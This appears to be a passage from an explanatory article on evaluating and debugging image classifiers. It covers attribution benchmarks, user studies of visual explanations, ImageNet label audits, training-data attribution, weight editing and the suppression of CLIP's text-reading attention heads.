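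Another score measures whether explanations can distinguish between classes. It takes two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture, and checks whether the explanation for each species gives more weight to the parts that species shares. This is similar to asking which parts of a high-top resemble an ankle boot and which resemble a sandal. BagNet scored 0.99 and ProtoPNet 0.46, where guessing would score about 0.5.

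Removing parts one at a time can underestimate redundant evidence, as in the earlier example of eyelets and vertical edges. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats the parts as if they acted separately. The four networks in *SIC* also classified 94% to 100% of the birds correctly, so their scores mostly apply to explanations of correct answers.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) and *ConEx* (2026) still use FunnyBirds to evaluate new attribution methods, and researchers have also built successors. In *FunnyNodules*, Gallée, Xiong and colleagues (2025) generate abstract pictures of lung nodules and grade them from 1 to 5 using a chosen rule based on properties such as roundness. Under this rule, roundness has the opposite effect on the grade if the nodule has an internal structure. The networks they tested learned the effect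 of roundness correctly only for nodules without an internal structure.

They also compared one transformer's attention maps with the regions that defined each property. The maps followed the nodule's general outline but matched those regions only loosely. The maps may be at fault, or the network may not have learned to use the right regions.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the rule that generated the data from what the network actually uses, and they test explanations against the latter. For one of their benchmarks, they turned the FunnyBirds pictures into black-and-white silhouettes and tested six attribution methods. Integrated gradients and a related method, DeepLIFT, produced the maps with the highest average overlap with the true importances, at 0.38 out of 1.

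The standard deviation was 0.43, close to the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. This suggests that many maps were either nearly right or almost entirely wrong, so the average is a poor guide to how far to trust the map of any one shoe. The ranking also depended on the measure. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered pictures, had the lowest overlap, at 0.29, but the best score for separating relevant from irrelevant areas, at 0.93. Integrated gradients scored 0.51 on that measure, about the same as a random map.

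### Guessing the wrong label

In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) studied real errors instead of planted ones. They showed 150 crowd workers ImageNet pictures that a network had misclassified, along with the correct labels. The workers had to guess the network's wrong label from five options: that label and four chosen at random from ImageNet's remaining labels. Some workers also saw five visual explanations: three masks that kept only the most important 20%, 40% or 50% of the picture, a Grad-CAM map and a SmoothGrad map.

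The first experiment used 200 pictures, half with explanations and half without, and collected nine answers per picture. Workers guessed correctly 73% of the time with explanations and 81% without them. But the two conditions used different pictures, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment fixed these problems by using another 200 pictures in both conditions, with a separate group of workers for each. It collected five answers per picture in each condition. Accuracy was 63% with explanations and 73% without them.

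Before the experiments, Shen and Huang had inspected 1,000 errors and sorted them into five types. These are the results for each type in the second experiment:

| Type of error | Pictures | Accuracy with explanations | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the object resembled another class | 44 | 57% | 52% |
| The network named another object in the picture | 20 | 74% | 71% |
| The object resembled another class | 112 | 66% | 84% |
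| The network relied on the surroundings | 18 | 41% | 59% |
| The dataset's label may have been wrong | 6 | 67% | 77% |

Only the drops for similar objects and for surroundings were statistically significant. Errors between similar objects, which would include the high-top, account for nearly all of the net loss in accuracy.

The random options probably made these errors easy to guess without help. If the choices for a high-top were "ankle boot", "teapot", "volcano", "goldfish" and "violin", most people would choose "ankle boot" from the photograph alone. An explanation could then add little, and a mask that hid most of the shoe might distract them. Workers also didn't have to say why the network made the mistake, so they could choose "ankle boot" correctly while wrongly blaming the colour of the canvas. Shen and Huang suggest that the explanations may be inaccurate, particularly when the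 network is wrong, or that heat maps may be a poor way to convey the information. They also note that showing all five explanations together may have made each less effective.

### What newer studies measure

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers. The researchers chose two families of leaves that people couldn't tell apart by shape, so that the explanations would matter. Uninformative explanations made participants worse at predicting the answers, which suggests that a bad explanation can be worse than none.

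In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 crowd workers judged how well visual explanations matched the areas that a classifier attended to. This measures whether an explanation seems to fit, but not whether it helps someone find the cause of an error. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) comes closer to diagnosis by asking people to mark concepts that seem irrelevant to a class, so that the researchers can remove them. But a concept can look irrelevant without having caused a particular mistake. Neither task would reveal whether a tool saves an investigator time without improving accuracy.

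### Could a trained engineer do better?

These results don't show that the tools are useless to experts. Shen and Huang deliberately studied ordinary users rather than the engineers who build and train networks. Their workers saw a fixed set of explanations and couldn't investigate further. An engineer could choose other pictures, map the margin instead of one logit, and run an ablation to test a suspicion. Engineers also often know how the training photographs were collected, so they may know which cues to suspect. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, several methods could confirm a visible cue once someone thought to look for it, which supports part of this defence.

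The evidence from experts is limited. The Barlow study had no comparison group, and 51 of the 200 participants in the 2022 study were machine learning researchers or practitioners, but the median ratings above combine them with everyone else. In a more direct test, engineers would look for an unknown fault planted in a network, with only half of them given the tool, and researchers would record how many identified the fault correctly and how long they took. The test would also need to include newer tools, such as sparse autoencoders and Vi-CD, which were not tested in the 2020 and 2022 studies.

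## What causes do traces uncover, and does removing them remove the error?

Investigations of real misclassifications repeatedly find the same few causes: a wrong or ambiguous label, a second object in the picture, parts that two classes share, a spurious cue, or written text. Each tends to leave a different trace. If the label is wrong, the evidence for the network's answer usually lies on the main object and makes sense to a person. If the picture contains a second object, the maps for the network's answer and the given label mark different things. If the two classes share parts, both maps mark the same place, and the two scores are often close. With a spurious cue, the evidence lies outside the object, and with written text, it lies on the letters. An investigator can mistake one pattern for another, so the best check is to remove the suspected cause and see whether the error disappears.

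### Wrong labels and second objects

One photograph in ImageNet's validation set is labelled "pier" but shows a suspension bridge and a cliff. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, corrected the label while relabelling all 50,000 validation pictures. A network that answers "suspension bridge" here is right, and tracing its supposed mistake would probably lead to the cables and towers. Wong and colleagues found that their network often confused "pier" and "suspension bridge", and labels like this one may account for some of that confusion.

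Seven annotators, helped by suggestions from several models, drew boxes around the objects that stood out in each picture. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, that 33.3% of the pictures showed several classes, and that 3.8% showed none of ImageNet's classes, so no answer could be right for those pictures. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) lists similar faults, such as a digital watch labelled "stopwatch". Some classes are also badly defined. *Bugs in the Data* (2022) examined ImageNet's 269 classes of wild animals with the help of ecologists and found that 11.5% were unclear and 11.9% overlapped with other classes.

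Wrong labels are more common among a network's errors than among pictures in general, because a correct answer to a mislabelled picture counts as an error. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new annotations to check the labels and counted 11.1% of them as wrong. A ResNet-50 misclassified about a quarter of the pictures, and 28% of those had a wrong label. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels misclassified the same 1,892 pictures. Of those with a clear annotation, 61% had a wrong label, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object. An investigator who traces the errors that every network makes will therefore mostly be tracing faults in the dataset.

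These audits can also be wrong. An earlier relabelling put the share of wrong labels at 15.7%, and Guo found that the two audits agreed on whether a label was right for only 86% of the pictures.

The expert panel that Peychev and colleagues cite comes from *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022). The panel reviewed 676 apparent mistakes by a vision transformer with three billion parameters and judged that 298 were not mistakes. Earlier researchers had already approved several labels for these pictures where appropriate. In one case, the network answered "cassette" for a picture labelled "tape player", and the panel accepted both.

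A faulty label can also go unnoticed because the network repeats it, as happened with the cars labelled "cassette player". EVA-02, the most accurate network that Volkov and colleagues tested, scored 91.33% with the old labels and 91.38% with the new ones. Their detailed figures imply that it repeated the old label for at least a third of the 4,150 mislabelled pictures that did show some ImageNet class.

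### Shared parts and misleading surroundings

Of the 378 mistakes that the panel upheld, 64.0% confused similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In another 14.3%, the picture showed something outside ImageNet's classes that resembled the network's answer, such as a chinchilla that the network called a hamster. The panel attributed 13.8% to spurious cues and 7.9% to unusual examples of a class. It judged 40.7% of the mistakes "major", meaning obviously wrong to a person who understood the classes.

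The panel sorted these mistakes by looking at pictures, not by tracing activations. It blamed a spurious cue when the network labelled an image "desktop computer" that showed a desk with a monitor and a mouse but no visible computer. This explanation is plausible, but removing the monitor from the image and running the network again would test it better. Most confused pairs of classes occurred only once or twice, and the most common pairs five times, so repairing a few classes would have corrected few errors.

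In *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications*, Bennett and Min (2020) tried to distinguish errors caused by similar shapes from errors caused by irrelevant content. They trained six convolutional networks of different designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. All six networks confused cats with dogs and cars with trucks in both directions, and the researchers attributed this to similar shapes. All six also labelled frogs as cats more often than the reverse, and three did the same with ships and planes, labelling ships as planes more often. The researchers suspected that irrelevant content caused these mainly one-way confusions.

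The direction of a confusion is weak evidence of its cause, because a network may favour one class over another for reasons unrelated to the background. The frog mistake also fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that interference varies between networks, since all six networks made it. When Bennett and Min compared the networks' scores for the right and wrong classes, they found no significant difference between the two kinds of error.

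They then tested the background explanation on two photographs of ships that VGG16 had labelled "plane". In both, an attribution map placed much of the evidence outside the ship. They drew boxes around the 5% of pixels with the highest attribution and set everything in the boxes except the ship to zero. VGG16 then labelled both pictures correctly. This supports the explanation for these two pictures, but it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the method reduces misclassification, because they reported no error rate. Zeroing boxes in random places might also have changed the labels.

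Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) ran a larger test of the effect of surroundings in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*. They used software to outline objects and backgrounds in existing pictures and repaint them in another style. Repainting grass lowered VGG16's accuracy on "croquet ball" by 25% but had no effect on "collie". The collie result matters because repainting could have made any picture harder to recognise. The network also relied on the presence of people in pictures to recognise the tench, which fits the hand and finger features found with Summit for that fish.

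### From a fence to an image search

Feature visualisation has exposed another bias of this kind. Researchers synthesised an image for the "fence" output of InceptionV3, a network trained on ImageNet, and noticed people behind the fence. They checked the 1,300 training pictures in that class and found a few of people confined behind fences. They then gave Google's reverse image search a picture from the class in which a person was more prominent than the fence, and it returned the Wikipedia entry on chain-link fencing.

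The researchers consider a connection between ImageNet and Google's search likely but impossible to verify. What the visualisation suggested about the training pictures is well supported, because the pictures themselves confirmed it. The evidence for the connection to Google's search is much weaker, because the photograph did contain a fence and a search engine trained on other pictures might have given the same result. The researchers' image for "sunglass" also shows why they needed to check the training pictures. They thought they saw deserts reflected in the lenses. The training pictures did contain reflected landscapes, but the deserts were the researchers' own interpretation.

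### Tracing an error back to training pictures

Training-data attribution gives each training picture a score for its effect on a particular output. One approach adds up the effects of the individual training steps. In the last layer, leaving out the biases, one step on a training picture with embedding *h*(*t*) changes the high-top's margin by

Δ*m* = η · [(*y*(boot) − *p*(boot)) − (*y*(sneaker) − *p*(sneaker))] · (*h*(*t*) · *h*)

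where η is the step size, *y* is 1 for the training picture's label and 0 for other classes, and *p* is the network's softmax value for that picture. The last term is the inner product of the two embeddings, which is large if the network represents the pictures similarly.

Suppose someone mislabelled a canvas high-top in the training set as "ankle boot". Its activations are 1.8 for shaft, 1.0 for toe cap, 1.4 for laces and 0.5 for dark surface, so its inner product with our high-top is 7.3. If the network gives it a probability of 0.6 for "ankle boot" and 0.4 for "sneaker", a step of size 0.01 raises the margin by 0.01 × 0.8 × 7.3 ≈ 0.058. A leather boot with 2.5 for shaft and 2.0 for dark surface is almost as similar to our high-top, with an inner product of 6.6. But the network gives it 0.98 for "ankle boot" and 0.01 for "sneaker", so the same step raises the margin by only 0.002, about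 a thirtieth of the mislabelled shoe's effect.

Influence functions use the shape of the loss around the final weights to estimate how removing a training picture would change the network. They assume that training has reached a minimum and that the removal would move the weights only slightly. Large networks often don't meet these conditions, so the estimate can differ from the result of retraining. Even an exact score can mislead, because if thirty mislabelled high-tops cause an error together, removing any one of them may change almost nothing. The scores are most useful for choosing pictures to inspect, and removing the whole group and retraining tests whether those pictures caused the error.

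Vasudevan and colleagues used a simpler method: they looked up the ten training pictures closest to each misclassified one. For a picture wrongly labelled "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes but no dishwasher. For a hammer labelled "shovel", all ten showed shovels standing upright outdoors. These pictures suggest plausible causes, but the embeddings used to measure closeness came from the network before its final training on ImageNet. Closeness also isn't the same as influence, as the leather boot shows.

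The researchers found 797 validation pictures that also appeared in the training set, always with a different label. After they removed the 831 training copies and retrained a ResNet-50, its accuracy on those 797 pictures rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. The copies had therefore probably caused some of the errors, but most remained. The larger network improved only from 42.5% to 45.1%. About two thirds of the copies that the researchers could check had acceptable labels, so in many of these errors the network had probably given a second correct label.

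### Changing the data or the weights

Correcting a wrong label in a test set changes the network's score but not the network itself. Correcting one in a training set has no effect until someone retrains the network. If the training set has too few high-tops, a developer can add more with the label "sneaker", but can't choose what the network learns from them. Retraining only the last layer limits the changes to the weights on existing features. Ju and colleagues' repairs of this kind produced uneven gains.

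Editing changes chosen weights directly. Santurkar and colleagues wanted VGG16 to treat snowy roads like ordinary ones. They took one picture of a police van, replaced the road with snow, and recorded the activations entering and leaving a chosen layer. They then altered that layer so that the input for snow would produce the output for road. For a layer with weights *W*, the edit has the form

*W*′ = *W* + Λ · (*C*⁻¹*d*)ᵀ

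where *d* is the main direction of the inputs for snow, *C* summarises how other inputs vary, and the method searches for the Λ that best produces the desired output. The edit affects each input in proportion to its inner product with *C*⁻¹*d*. If *C*⁻¹*d* were (0.6, 0.8), for example, the input (0.6, 0.8) would receive the full change and (0.8, −0.6) would receive none. Inputs that don't resemble snow should therefore produce nearly the same output as before.

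The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while further training on the same single example did not. The edit caused only three new errors among 246 ImageNet pictures containing snow. In a second experiment, the researchers caused CLIP to make errors by attaching the word "iPod" to household objects. Editing the model to treat the word as a blank area corrected all of these errors. Further training also corrected many of them, but it had side effects, such as making the model associate the word with the object in the training example.

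In a larger test, the researchers repainted parts of pictures to create errors, then edited the network using examples from one class. With only three examples, the edits often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Further training typically caused more errors in those classes than it corrected. The transfer to other classes suggests that the edits changed how the network handled the repainted material rather than just its answer for one class. But the researchers already knew what to edit because they had created the errors.

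The best place for an edit isn't necessarily where the error began. In *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) collected 100 pictures of volleyball that a vision transformer had labelled "basketball". They compared edits to different groups of three layers, and found that changing the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance between correcting the labels of similar pictures and preserving those of unrelated ones. This result doesn't show that the confusion arose in those layers. They also cite work on language models suggesting that finding where a network stores knowledge may not reliably show where to edit the network.

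*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) edits a whole class at once instead of correcting individual images. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) includes a task in which a language model edits a classifier's weights and is scored on both the errors it corrects and the correct predictions it preserves.

### Suppressing the parts that read text

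Suppression removes a component's output without changing the weights. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) used it against CLIP's tendency to name a word written on a picture, which Vi-CD's steering also reduced. They added text to 10,000 photographs and measured how much each attention head attended from the class token to the text. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they blocked heads one at a time from writing to the class token. They kept each change that improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text, and ended the search before the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures reached one percentage point. The final sets of blocked heads contained at most 10.1% of the heads.

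Suppression raised the accuracy of five sizes of CLIP by 16.7 to 22.1 percentage points on a 100-class version of ImageNet with misleading text added to the images. On the same classes without added text, accuracy changed by less than 0.7 points. On the other two ordinary collections, the largest loss was 1.74 points, on aircraft. In a version of CLIP for diagnosing skin lesions, added text had lowered accuracy by up to 22%, and suppression then raised it by up to 19.3%.

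Part of the gain on ImageNet was expected, because the researchers chose the heads using the same kind of altered picture. Results on other pictures are stronger evidence. On one set of real photographs with misleading text, suppressing the heads raised a mid-sized model's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%. The researchers also varied the heads' attention gradually, and the text affected the answer less as the heads attended more to the class token and less to the picture.

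Suppression also removes the ability to read text, which is sometimes useful. Volkov and colleagues marked 284 single-class ImageNet pictures in which recognising the object requires reading text. Such pictures are so rare that a network could get much worse at them with little effect on its average accuracy.

### When does a repair support the trace?

Suppose a trace attributes the label "ankle boot" to the high-top's shaft. One developer sets the shaft's weights for both classes to zero. Another ignores the trace and retrains the last layer, which happens to double the difference between the toe cap's two weights. The table shows the margins for the high-top and two other shoes.

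| Shoe | Before | Shaft weights removed | Toe-cap difference doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canvas high-top | 0.96 | −2.44 | −1.44 |
| Same shoe without a white toe cap | 3.36 | −0.04 | 3.36 |
| Brown boot with a shaft of 2.5 and laces of 1.5 | 3.65 | −0.60 | 3.65 |

Removing the shaft weights and retraining both correct the original high-top, but only removing the weights also corrects the version without a toe cap, as we would expect if the shaft caused the error. Retraining corrected the first shoe by strengthening the evidence for "sneaker", so its success doesn't tell us whether the shaft was the cause. Removing the shaft weights is a useful test of the trace, but it is a bad repair because it also makes the network classify a real boot as a "sneaker".

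A repair supports a trace if it corrects the errors it should and leaves other predictions unchanged, and if random changes of equal size don't have the same effect. The last condition is hard to meet with a single picture. Removing the shaft weights lowers the difference between the two class scores by 1.7, but changing the weights for the toe cap, the laces or the dark surface to lower it by the same amount would also correct the original high-top. On the version without a toe cap, only the change to the shaft works. The comparison should therefore cover a group of errors that the investigator chose before making the repair.

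Retraining needs a further control, because a new run can produce different errors even with the same data. A developer who adds pictures of high-tops to the training set should also retrain several times without them. If the original error disappears in 30 of 100 runs without the new pictures, its disappearance in one run with them is weak evidence that a shortage of high-tops caused the error.
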